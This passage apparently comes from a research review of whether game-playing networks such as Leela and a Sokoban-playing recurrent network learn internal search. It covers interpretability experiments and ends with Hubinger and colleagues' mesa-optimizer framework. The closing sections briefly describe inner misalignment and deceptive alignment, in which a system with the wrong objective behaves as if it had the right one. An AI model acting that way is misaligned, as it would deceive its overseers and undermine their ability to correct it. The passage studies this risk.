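The forgotten puzzles partly match what we should see if the network were verifying a move, because the activations contain a line for one move and the network plays another, often a quiet one. But the line leads to a win, so the network should have accepted the move if it had followed the line to the end and judged it correctly.

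Verification could still explain the result if the network underestimated the line. Its value estimates don't rule this out, because they come from separate forward passes on later positions. They nearly always favour the position after the correct move, with an average estimated chance of winning of 75.6%, but the network may evaluate the line more accurately once the sacrifice is on the board than it could when choosing the move.

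At the puzzle position itself, the average estimate is only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the network's own move probabilities. A position's value should equal the average value of the positions after each move, weighted by how likely the player is to choose that move. This calculation gives 23.0%, close to the direct estimate. The correct move contributes more than half of that 23.0%, even though the network gives it an average probability of only 16.9%. So the estimate may be low because the network is unlikely to play the winning move, rather than because it rates the move poorly.

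One problem with this explanation is that Leela's value estimate is trained on games played with external search, which almost always finds the solution to these puzzles. A network that had fully recognised the win should therefore predict a win, even if its own first choice was a different move. The low estimate suggests that the single pass did not work out the line completely, or that the result did not reach the value output. In either case, the network could still have checked the line and rated it too low.

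The effect of cutting links is harder to reconcile with a strict threshold. Once v(p) is below the threshold, making the line look even worse should change nothing. Yet in more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, cutting the single link in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, so the line was still supporting a move that the network had already passed over.

A simpler explanation is that the network adds up several influences. Suppose that general preferences put a sacrifice 2 points of log odds behind a quiet move, and that look-ahead adds 1.5 points to the sacrifice. If these are the only two candidates, look-ahead raises the probability of the sacrifice from 12% to 38%, but the network still plays the quiet move. Erasing the line would lower the probability to 12% again. Steering the network away from caution could add more than the remaining half point and make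 it play the sacrifice. This explains the main results without any step at which the network accepts or rejects a line. However, a threshold that acts gradually could produce similar numbers, so the experiments are stronger evidence against an all-or-nothing verdict than against verification in general.

The solved puzzles also contain changes that a single proposal with a safe default would not produce. In Sandmann and colleagues' example of a changing first choice, described earlier, the winning knight sacrifice is the top choice at layer 11, falls behind a quiet rook move at layer 12 and then returns to the top. A move favoured at an intermediate layer may not be a proposal that the network is checking, but if each change of preference were a rejection, the network would have considered more than one proposal and finished with the sharpest.

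The forgotten puzzles also provide little evidence about how the network treats a line that really is bad. In the gain formula, correct rejections offset mistaken ones, but the forgotten puzzles contain only mistaken rejections. The full network is far stronger in games than the readout at layer 13, so the changes in the last layer must help on balance. Some of that improvement may come from converting the activations into the form that the policy output requires.

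It is also unclear whether the network examines the quiet moves. The queen retreat in the first example had less than 0.2% probability up to layer 12, which fits a default that appears late, but the pawn advance in the third example was a serious candidate for several layers. These moves are not reliably safe either. Stockfish rates the rook check as almost equal, but it rates the player as nearly five pawns behind after the queen retreat. On average, 27% of the network's probability in forgotten puzzles goes to moves that Stockfish rates as losing.

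Positions like Position Two would be a better test, because there the tempting first move fails only at the end of its line. Researchers could first check that the network rejects this move and plays a quiet one, then alter the position so that the quiet move also loses, but only several moves later and in a way the network has not learned to recognise. A network that checks only one proposed move would still play the quiet move, because it never works out where this default leads, while a network that searches would look for another move.

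## Tree search that holds one branch at a time

A network that rejects one line could examine another instead of falling back on an unexamined default. If it clears each line before starting the next, it is searching, even though its activations never contain more than one line at a time.

### What depth-first search has to remember

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, define depth-first search for path-finding, the task of getting from one vertex (point) of a graph to another along one-way links. From the current vertex, the search moves to a neighbour it has not visited and marks it as visited. If none remains, it goes back to the vertex it came from and tries another branch there. It stops when it reaches the target or runs out of branches.

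The search therefore has to store the marks and the path to the current vertex, but not abandoned branches. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) proves that a two-layer transformer can carry out this procedure one written step at a time. Each step mainly records the current vertex, its parent, its neighbours and the marks.

In a game, the search must also keep the best result so far at each level of the tree, as Shannon's program did. If it tries moves in a fixed order, the current move shows which ones it has already tried. With 30 legal moves in every position, a search three moves deep evaluates 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 end positions, but it needs to hold at most three moves and three values at a time.

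### Position Two in two different orders

In the worked example, only the first moves compete, so the search needs to store just one move and one value. In Position Two, it proceeds like this:

| Order | Step | Line held | Value at its end | Best first move so far | Already tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | a, a2, a3 | −0.4 | a (−0.4) | a |
| | 2 | b, b2, b3 | +0.1 | b (+0.1) | a, b |
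| | 3 | c, c2, c3 | +0.9 | c (+0.9) | a, b, c |
| a, c, b | 1 | a, a2, a3 | −0.4 | a (−0.4) | a |
| | 2 | c, c2, c3 | +0.9 | c (+0.9) | a, c |
| | 3 | b, b2, b3 | +0.1 | c (+0.9) | a, b, c |

The network plays c in either order, which gives it the full average of 0.9 over the two positions.

The order affects what a researcher would find in the activations at the end of the search. If the network searches in the order a, b, c, the last line in the activations belongs to the move it plays. If it searches in the order a, c, b, the activations hold b's line at the end, but the network plays c. It must have stored c before moving on to b, or restored it afterwards. It no longer needs c2 or c3, because the value +0.9 already summarizes where that line leads.

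This minimal version does not fit Leela well. After layer 12, a probe could read the third move of the correct line in 92% of the test puzzles. If the search tried three moves in random order, the best one would come last only a third of the time, and the probe should often have failed. A sequential search in Leela would have to keep a copy of its best line, return to that line at the end, or stop once it found a line that was good enough.

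Stopping early suits these puzzles because no line can beat one that ends in checkmate. In the worked example, a search that stops at the first line worth at least 0.5 examines only a in Position One but continues to c in Position Two. It still averages 0.9, and it always plays the last line it holds.

### Signs of a search in sequence

Recording the whole computation could reveal a serial search that a single snapshot would miss. Probes for a3, b3 and c3 should each be most accurate at a different layer or tick, with one line fading as the next appears. In a parallel search, the lines would overlap. If their order varies between positions, averaging across positions would obscure the sequence, so researchers would have to track it within single positions.

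The network should keep the best value after it stops representing the line that produced it. If it considers the lines in the order a, c, b, and an experimenter lowers the stored value from +0.9 to 0 after the second step, b's value of +0.1 will be higher than the stored value. The network should then play b, even though none of the three lines has changed.

The network also needs a record of the moves it has tried, or it would keep returning to a, its first guess. Erasing that record should make it examine a again, perhaps leaving no time for c. A feed-forward network, however, needs no separate record if one block of layers always examines the most likely move and the next block examines the second most likely.

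Such marks can be hard to use. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out a depth-first tour of a tree. To return to a parent at the right time, the network has to recognise that it has visited all k children. When the records of these visits were scattered through the text, accuracy fell roughly as r^k, where r is the accuracy of retrieving one record. With r = 0.99, that would give 96% for 4 children and 72% for 32. Performance recovered when the text listed the visited children at the current step.

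Changing preferences are weaker evidence, because a network can favour a move without working out a line for it. The move Leela favours changes from layer to layer. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) found something similar in a language model that runs the same block of four layers 30 times. On multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases. Cui and Ye call this search with backtracking, but the model may have combined quick evidence for one answer with slower evidence for another, without returning to an earlier choice and following a new branch.

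The evidence from puzzle-solving networks is also disputed. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a recurrent network whose intermediate answers to Sudoku puzzles resemble depth-first search, with digits that appear and later disappear. In mazes, the same kind of network seems to explore several paths at once. The paper does not claim to have identified the algorithm. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) argues that the network guesses, because it usually settles on the first stable state it reaches, even if that state is wrong.

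Earlier work had found signs of breadth-first search, which explores all branches level by level, in a model that reasons through internal states instead of words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that comparison models without the supposed mechanism could produce such patterns too, so the patterns alone don't establish that a model searches this way. Changing a stored value or a mark and checking the effect on later steps would be a much stronger test.

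### How many branches fit into 15 layers

A program runs the same instructions for every branch, but each layer of a feed-forward network has its own weights and runs once per pass. If layers 0 to 3 work out the line after move a, other layers must learn their own copy of the same computation to work out the line after move b.

*Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied questions that require a language model to look up one fact and then use it to look up another. The model sometimes finds the first fact too late, after the layers that could look up the second have already run. Copying the state from a later layer back into an earlier one gave the model enough layers for the second step, and it then answered some questions it had previously gotten wrong.

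Jenner and colleagues found that the third move's square matters in Leela up to about layer 11, which leaves 12 layers, 0 to 11, for working out lines. For a rough estimate, suppose each move takes one or two layers, and evaluating the end of the line and storing the result takes one more.

| Length of each line | Lines in sequence, one layer per move | Lines in sequence, two layers per move |
|---|---|---|
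| 3 moves | 3 | 1 |
| 5 moves | 2 | 1 |
| 7 moves | 1 | 0 |

These figures are assumed rather than measured. A layer might cover several moves with a shortcut, as the Go network seems to do with ladders. But if the estimate is roughly right, one pass can compute only one to three short lines in sequence, far fewer than the 30 or so legal moves.

Leela's knight, bishop and rook heads are spread fairly evenly over its layers, with between one and two of each type per layer on average. A sequential search would need this repetition, but so would a network that updates its representation of the board in several stages.

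The timing of information flow within the network is slight evidence that Leela does not examine lines one at a time. If it did, information about future moves should flow back to first moves in several layers, yet one head in layer 12 stands out. However, the researchers kept only puzzles whose solution a weak network considered unlikely, so if Leela examined likely moves first, it would tend to reach the correct move late. Earlier heads might carry back the results of rejected lines, but the experiments did not test this.

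The recurrent Sokoban network runs its three layers once per tick and gets three ticks per game step. That makes nine layer runs per step, fewer than Leela's 15. But it uses the same weights at every tick, so it has to learn the search procedure only once, and its internal state carries over to the next step. If a three-move line takes four ticks, including one for evaluation, the 30 ticks in ten steps are enough for seven lines, although some may become outdated as the player moves.

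### Path-finding transformers mostly work in parallel

Path-finding puzzles are a good test of how transformers use a limited number of layers, because researchers know every possible route. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 nodes. The network was given a tree's links, its root and a goal at the end of a branch, and had to write the path from root to goal. It wrote the correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

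The network starts from the goal. Its first layer joins the two ends of each link, and each later layer moves from a node to its parent, so the network can cover five links. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by replacing a head's output with its output on another tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. For paths of up to five links, the network performed almost as well as before, so little besides the node mattered in the head's output.

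For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at input positions it does not otherwise need, then joins them. Overwriting these partial paths had no effect on performance for paths of up to four links and very little at five, but it clearly hurt performance on longer ones.

On short paths, this network can find the right line without comparing it with any other, because every node in a tree has only one parent and climbing from the goal involves no choice. Jenner suggested that Leela might also work backwards from a desirable future move, but in chess many positions can lead to the same checkmate, and the opponent chooses half the moves.

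In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next vertex on a path to a goal in a graph. A vertex could have several parents, so a search could take wrong turns going either forward or backward. When the training puzzles had no useful shortcuts and an even mix of depths, a six-layer network solved graphs of up to 41 vertices almost perfectly.

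To find the network's method, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and parts of the input, and traced which links between positions mattered. For each vertex, the network stores a set of other vertices that can be reached from it. If vertex 1 can reach 3 and vertex 3 can reach 5, a layer can merge the two facts and record that 1 can reach 5. It does this for many vertices at once, so the distance covered can double with every layer. They found this method in almost all the puzzles they examined, but not in an untrained network.

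This counts as search because the network can judge each possible next step by whether it leads to the goal. But the network explores the branches in parallel, so a snapshot would contain many partial paths.

Merging paths also lets a network search much further with the same number of layers. Ma and Sojoudi prove that, with suitable weights, a transformer with k layers (at least three) can check for a target up to 1 + 2^(k−3) steps away, which is 9 steps for six layers and 4,097 for 15. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L. A network that followed one branch at one step per layer would get no further than 15 steps in 15 layers, with no layers left for a second branch. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased towards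 parallel methods.

Training does not always produce a method that reaches so far. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star graphs, in which several chains of equal length extend from a centre and the network must choose the one that ends at the target. They trained each network on a single depth and rewarded only the final answer. A small transformer learned to plan three steps ahead in one pass, while fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4 reached seven when given examples in the prompt. These limits may be less relevant to Leela, whose training games mix easy and hard positions, because Saparov and colleagues got much deeper planning from mixed training.

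When the small transformer succeeded with at least three chains, its attention concentrated on the chain containing the target and moved from the target towards the centre. With two chains, its attention was divided about equally between them. Xu and colleagues suggest that in this case the network follows one chain at random and, if it misses the target, chooses the other by elimination. The network would then be checking only one chain, which would be reliable here because one of the two must be right. But equal attention is also consistent with a network that follows both chains at once.

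*Spectral Journey* (2025) found that another path-finding network, a transformer trained on shortest paths, relies on distances between its learned representations of the graph's links. The network does not seem to extend paths layer by layer.

Transformers can learn depth-first search more directly when they write out their steps. Ma and Sojoudi show how two attention heads can do this. One gives a high score to each neighbour of the current vertex, but cancels the score if that neighbour already appears in the text. The other gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from, so the network backtracks only when there are no unvisited neighbours. The text serves as memory, and the network runs the same layers again for each new step. But Saparov and colleagues found that networks had more trouble learning to continue such a search as the graphs got larger.

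### MCTSnet, a network built to search in sequence

An older system shows what a network can do when its designers supply the parts it needs for sequential search. Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, built a network that imitates Monte Carlo tree search. It runs one simulation after another, each from the present position:

1. One subnetwork chooses moves, using the memory stored at each position, until the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree.
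2. Another subnetwork turns the new position into a list of 128 numbers, which becomes its memory.
3. A third works back along the path and updates the memory at each earlier position.
4. After the last simulation, a fourth subnetwork reads the memory at the present position and chooses the move.

All simulations use the same weights, and an exact simulator of the game supplies the future positions. The network learns where to search, what to store and how to combine the results, but its designers fixed the order of the steps.

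With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of Sokoban levels. An ordinary tree search with a trained value network solved about 30% with the same number of simulations, and needed 20 times as many to match MCTSnet. A version that also had a trained policy network solved about 65%.

Guez and colleagues also tested whether the simulated futures mattered. They trained a network of the same design with a fake simulator that always returned the present position. This network could do as much computation as MCTSnet but had no access to future positions, and it solved fewer levels.

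MCTSnet follows one path at a time but keeps a memory of every position it has visited in the tree. A researcher who looked only at the current simulation would see one line and miss the results of up to 24 others.

The part that decides where to look was also hard to train. The final move depends on many such decisions, and a single error at the end gives little information about which of them was wrong. Guez and colleagues had to develop a special training method to get the best results, although even random simulations worked reasonably well. A network that computes several lines in parallel avoids these decisions, which is another reason to expect ordinary training to favour parallel methods.

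### Where a sequential search is plausible

The path-finding results do not carry over fully to chess. In those puzzles, the input has a place for every vertex, where the network can store results. Leela's input has places for the 64 squares of the present board, but none for the positions that might follow. Two lines that use different squares can be processed in the same layer fairly easily. If one line puts a rook on h4 and the other puts a queen there, their consequences may interfere, and computing the lines one after the other would avoid this.

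Existing tests of Leela provide little information about such cases. Cruz found evidence for two lines in puzzles where the lines' first and third moves land on four different squares, which should make parallel computation easiest. Researchers could instead choose positions where two good lines need the same square for different pieces, and check whether the lines appear in different layers.

Even there, Leela could fit only two or three short lines, so sequential search could at most supplement a mostly parallel computation. A longer sequential search is more plausible in a network that can reuse its weights and keep results between runs, as the Sokoban network can.

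## Plans revised over time in a network that plays Sokoban

The Sokoban network that Bush and colleagues examined has time to try one route after another, and it is easier to inspect than Leela. Researchers can watch its plan change from tick to tick and have traced many of the changes to particular weights.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 × 8 squares. There is no opponent, so a plan contains only the player's moves.

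*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced this type of network, the DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM). The later studies use DRC(3,3), named for its three layers and three ticks per game step. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from that square and its neighbours. Information therefore spreads gradually across the board, though a shortcut also sends a rough summary of the whole grid to every square.

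Unlike MCTSnet, the DRC has no built-in search procedure or model of the game. It learned from rewards alone, with a small penalty for each step, one point for each box on a target and ten points for finishing a level. After a billion game steps of training, it solved 99% of test levels. Three networks with some built-in planning structure solved between 56% and 84%.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues argued from the network's behaviour that it plans, partly because it solves more levels when it has more time. To test the effect of extra time, an experimenter holds the player still for the first few game steps. During each of these "thinking steps", the board stays the same while the network runs three more ticks.

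In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that six thinking steps raised the network's success rate by 4.7%, and by more in levels with long solutions. The network also walks in circles before it commits to a push, which seems to give it more time to plan. During these detours, the plan that probes could read changed 60% faster than at other times.

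Bush and colleagues tested the effect of thinking time with levels built around a corridor. One box stands next to a target at the entrance, and another box and target lie at the far end. If the player immediately pushes the first box onto the nearby target, the box blocks the corridor and the level becomes unsolvable. The network needed no thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels with a corridor 2 squares long, two steps when the corridor was 10 squares long and three when it was 14. In the longest corridors, probes showed a planned path growing backwards from the far end. When the path reached the entrance, the plan changed and the player moved the first box out of the way.

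These results are good evidence that the network builds its plan step by step, but a network that extended only one route would also need more time for a longer corridor. The benefit of thinking time did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, examined, so if the network searches, its workload differs from that of A*.

### Reading the plan as a map

Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. This standard is looser than the definition of search used here, because an agent that checked and repaired a single plan would meet it.

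To find plans, they trained probes to read two facts about every square: the direction in which a box will next leave it, and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Either answer can also be "never". They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed directions and false ones. In the second layer, the smallest probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 for the four box directions. The same probes scored at most 0.31 when given only the bare board, and at most 0.42 when also given the neighbouring squares.

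Bush and colleagues also tried to read the plan as a list of moves, using a separate probe for each of the next ten actions. These probes did only slightly better than probes applied to the board alone. The network's plan is more like a map of arrows, which gives each box a route but does not directly list the player's moves in order.

A single plan means something different in Sokoban than in chess, because the map can show routes for all four boxes at once as parts of one plan. To find out whether the network considers alternatives, researchers have to look for two routes for the same box or two boxes heading to the same target.

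### Routes that the network drops

In one handmade level, the first plan is to push a box down a corridor along the shortest route to a target. The box would block the corridor and cut the player off from another box. A few ticks later, a longer route has replaced the one through the corridor. In another level, the plan for three ticks is to push two boxes to the same target, although one of them can't reach any other. Over the next two ticks, the plan changes to send the other box to a different target.

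Bush and colleagues also changed levels during play. When they added a wall that blocked a planned route, the network found another route in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of five. They suggest that the network treats some routes as complete and stops working on them. This would be consistent with a search that stops at the first acceptable route, since one that kept looking for the best route would have switched every time.

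The researchers call this evidence qualitative. They built these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, and they did not measure how often the network replaces bad plans in ordinary levels. The examples also fit a network that keeps one plan and repairs it locally, but they count against a simple greedy rollout, which would not change the start of a route because of a problem further along.

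### Steering the player with the probes' directions

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plan influences behaviour by building levels with a short and a long route to the same result. In one set, the player can take either of two paths to the boxes. In the other, one box can reach its target by either of two routes. The network normally takes the short route.

They then added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. Each set had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals.

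| Layer altered | Player's path, probe directions | Player's path, random directions | Box's route, probe directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control results for the player's path varied widely between sets of random directions, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points, so the clearest comparison is for the box's route in the third layer, where random directions almost never worked. In Sokoban, the network uses the pattern that the probes read. Jenner had tried something similar with the probe for Leela's third move but could not make Leela play towards a different future move.

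Bush and colleagues could also partly make up for the missing thinking time by adding an arrow for either the player entering the corridor or the box moving aside. They tested this on 200 corridor levels that the network never solved without extra time, and either arrow helped it solve them. In the second layer, the player's arrow worked well, while the box's arrow did no better than the control. In the third layer, the box's arrow was more effective. They suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans for the player and plans for the box in or just after the second layer.

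### How a route grows and how it fails

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without probes. They studied another DRC(3,3) network, from the 2024 study. Its three layers have 96 channels in total, each with one number per square. They inspected the channels by hand and identified 59 "path channels": 20 for pushing boxes in a particular direction, 10 for the player's moves and 29 that combine several directions. If a "box right" channel is active on a square, a box there will go right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

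To check these labels, they repeatedly erased what a group of channels had stored and let the network recompute it from the current board and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, because erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

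They also changed the channels to make the player take a different next action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the player's channels, which matter mainly when the player is not pushing a box. It worked in about 99% of cases for channels that hold only the next action, but those channels carry little information about longer plans. The test counted as a success any case where at least one alternative action worked. By that measure, the 2024 study's box probe had scored 82.5%, but its average over all the alternatives was 49.3%.

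The main advance was to explain from the weights how the network builds a route:

1. Weights that respond to boxes, targets and the player activate path channels on nearby squares.
2. Other weights extend these short pieces square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when it cannot continue.
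3. Obstacles and targets add negative activation, which stops the route from running through a wall or past its goal.
4. If a route hits an obstacle, the extension weights carry negative activation back along it and weaken the squares behind.
5. Channels for different directions inhibit each other on the same square, and the strongest suppresses the rest.

The network then copies the box's route into the player's channels, and further channels pick out the next action.

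Taufeeque and colleagues traced one failed route on a 20 × 20 level. The network was extending a route backwards from the target. At a junction, the route continued straight because the weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning. It reached a wall, turned, and reached a second wall. Negative activation then spread back along the route to the junction, which allowed the route to take the other direction. This new branch joined the route extending forward from the box and completed the solution. When the researchers made the activation at the second wall positive, the network drew a route through the wall.

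They then searched 512 levels for similar cases, in which a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Changing the neighbour's negative activation to a positive one of the same size prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative activation also has other uses. But a positive neighbour can itself support a route through the extension weights, so setting the activation to zero would have been a better test of whether the negative signal causes the loss.

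### Two routes early and one later

In another handmade level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes are visible during the first game step, with similar activation on the box's square. Four ticks later, one direction dominates on that square, and the other route soon fades. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which the "down" and "right" channels inhibit each other, both routes stayed active.

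The network at first represents two competing routes, but one suppresses the other. A researcher who inspected it only after a few game steps would find one route and might wrongly conclude that the network had never represented another.

Taufeeque and colleagues came close to making this mistake in their 2024 study. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value. They had seen plans change, but they never found two plans at the same time and could not read a separate value for each. Their probes learned to predict what the network eventually did, so they learned to find the route it ended up taking. The researchers also excluded the first five steps of each episode from the probes' training and test data because the plan was still forming. In the level with two equal routes, the network has settled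 on one of them by then.

The 2024 conclusion at least partly stands after the later work, because the winning route may not have the best predicted outcome. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by placing two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long when complete and the other 7. When both were missing two squares, the longer route won because it reached the target with stronger activation. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, the shorter route won. In normal play, shorter routes usually win because they connect first.

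Taufeeque and colleagues compare this activation to a value function, which estimates how good an action is, and so argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Obstacles lower the activation and targets raise it, so it carries some information about whether a route will work. But it does not reflect the penalty for each step, and small differences between the weights can decide a tie. If "scoring" a route includes this kind of rough test, the network searches, but no one has shown that it predicts the outcome of each complete route and compares the results.

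### How close this comes to depth-first search

The network shares some features with a search that tries one branch at a time, but it works on many parts of the board at once.

| | Depth-first search | The Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | At the current position | At the boxes, the player and the targets |
| How it extends a route | One branch at a time | Several pieces in the same tick |
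| What it does at a dead end | Returns to the last choice and tries another branch | Weakens the route from the obstacle backwards, so that another direction can take over |
| How it avoids repeating a failure | Marks what it has tried | Researchers have found no separate record |
| How it chooses | Stops at the target, or compares stored values in a game | Lets the most active direction suppress the others |

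The network plans sequentially mostly within a single route. Each square's activation depends on a neighbour's, so a long route takes many ticks to build, and a signal from a dead end takes time to travel back. At the junction in the 20 × 20 level, the second branch grew only after the first had failed, much as in depth-first search. But the network was building the route from the box at the same time, and in the level with two equal routes it extended both together.

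This mixture suits the game. Extending a route usually requires only local information, so the network can apply the same weights to every square at once. Working from both ends also halves the distance each piece has to cover. Bush and colleagues liken the process to a parallel search from both ends, which is a more accurate description than depth-first search.

The network keeps no record of failures, which may matter in large levels. The original network solved the junction level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30, because activation fades along very long routes. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2, and the network then solved versions up to 40 × 40. With a factor of 1.4, the plan could get stuck in a loop and never switch to another route. A depth-first search that marked visited squares would have left the loop. This failure occurred in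 an altered network, on a board with 16 times the area of its training levels, so it is weak evidence about normal play.

The other readings fit the Sokoban network less well. A store of familiar multi-move patterns would not easily explain why the same weights build routes on much larger boards, or why the network that Bush and colleagues studied could plan for six boxes after training with four. If the network only verified one proposal, it would fall back on an unexamined default when that proposal failed, but here the replacement route also grows towards the target and has to avoid obstacles.

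### Limits of the evidence

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more copies of the network from different random starting points. They found the extension weights in all four and a clear pattern of inhibition in most of them. In the main network, the inhibition pattern appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

Researchers have still not explained the whole network. Of the 96 channels, 21 have no clear meaning. They do not know what makes the network leave one box and work on another, and a small change to a wall can change its route for no obvious reason. The mechanism they traced deals mainly with routes that run into walls. It does not fully explain the case in which a box would reach its target but cut the player off from the rest of the level. That case is the best evidence that the network predicts consequences, but the evidence consists largely of examples.

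Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI agents a trained network and asked them whether it plans, but withheld the published findings. On average, the agents recovered 8.33 of 11 findings from the study by Bush and colleagues, which Chung co-wrote. They did better on the findings from probes than on those about how plans form or those from interventions, and they missed the finding that routes grow from both ends.

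The Sokoban network and its task differ greatly from Leela and chess. The DRC has 1.29 million parameters, about one eightieth as many as the version of Leela in the look-ahead studies. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and most of a Sokoban plan consists of routes across it. In chess, pieces move in different ways, an opponent chooses every second move, and a capture can change what many other pieces can do, so a network could not plan a combination just by extending arrows from square to square.

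Bush and colleagues found signs of similar revision in a network without recurrence. They trained a feed-forward network, a ResNet with 24 blocks of layers, to play Sokoban and decoded its plan after each block. In one level, the first block's plan sent two boxes to the same target, and later blocks gave one of them a different target within the same forward pass. Leela could in principle revise a line in the same way between its early and late layers. But the evidence from the ResNet comes from four example levels, and the researchers did not trace the weights behind the revision.

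## Which readings would make the network a mesa-optimizer

Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it chooses and on what it uses to judge its options. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network could qualify under only some of the four readings.

### The parts of the definition

The definition requires a space of options, a search through it, a score for each option the search examines, and an explicit objective. A system with all four is an optimizer, and it is a mesa-optimizer if training produced the search. Shannon's chess program has all four. It searches the lines that begin with each legal move and scores the position at the end of each line with a formula, which is its objective.

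An objective is the rule that gives each option its score. In Shannon's program, the rule is a short formula in one place, and if a programmer reversed its sign, the same program would search for moves that lose its pieces. The program is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because a person designed the search.

Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not the results it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a way to do that. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not, in general, optimizers either, even though training optimizes them to make few errors. A chess policy network gives every legal move a score, and the player can take the highest. This does not make the network an optimizer, because an image classifier also scores every label. In an optimizer, the scores have to measure how well each option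 meets the objective.

The paper also distinguishes three kinds of objective. The base objective is the measure that training uses to select a network. The mesa-objective is the one a mesa-optimizer uses to choose among its options. The behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer from what the system does, and even a bottle cap has one. Someone who watched Leela play thousands of games might infer that its objective is to win, but Leela could have that behavioural objective without a mesa-objective.

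### Why learned search could be risky

A mesa-objective can agree with the base objective throughout training and still be different. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may still navigate skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

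They call the problem of closing the gap between the two objectives inner alignment. They also worry that search might arise unintentionally and lead a system to take extreme actions outside its intended role. One of the most dangerous possibilities, in their view, is deceptive alignment, in which a capable system with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one. In 2019 they were certain that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but did not know whether future ones would.

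To explain why training might produce search at all, they offer a simple model. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend across N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses directly, or on building a network that does x bits of optimization by itself in each situation. If building such a network costs f(x) bits, the total optimization applied to each situation is:

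(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that f(x) = 50x. With 10 situations, each bit of search takes away 5 bits of tuning per situation and adds only 1, so training should produce a network without search. With 1,000 situations, it takes away only 0.05 bits per situation and still adds 1. Search gives a net gain whenever N is above 50, because training has to divide its tuning among all the situations, while the network can direct all its search at the one it faces.

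Chess has an enormous number of positions, but they don't all need different policies, because a pattern recogniser can use the same pattern in many of them. Jenner and p.b. disagreed about how far this goes. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network trained to play chess well would have to learn something like a tree search. Jenner began the Leela project with a similar conviction about any network as strong as Leela. Leela's strength alone cannot confirm the prediction, because researchers still don't know how much of that strength comes from search.

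Ivan Vendrov argued against the prediction in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Search uses computation and memory that the network could have used to run a better policy. A search procedure may be a shorter description of good play than a long list of rules, but Vendrov doubts that training favours short descriptions strongly enough to outweigh this disadvantage. Hubinger and colleagues had themselves noted that pressure to compute quickly would favour ready-made rules, and that a network with memory between steps could search more easily. This fits the contrast between Leela and the recurrent Sokoban network.

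### The four readings against the definition

| Reading | Space of options | Search | Scoring | Explicit objective | Mesa-optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-move pattern recognition | Legal moves, but no plans | None: the position leads directly to a move | Learned preferences, without working out results | Not needed: training shaped the preferences | No |
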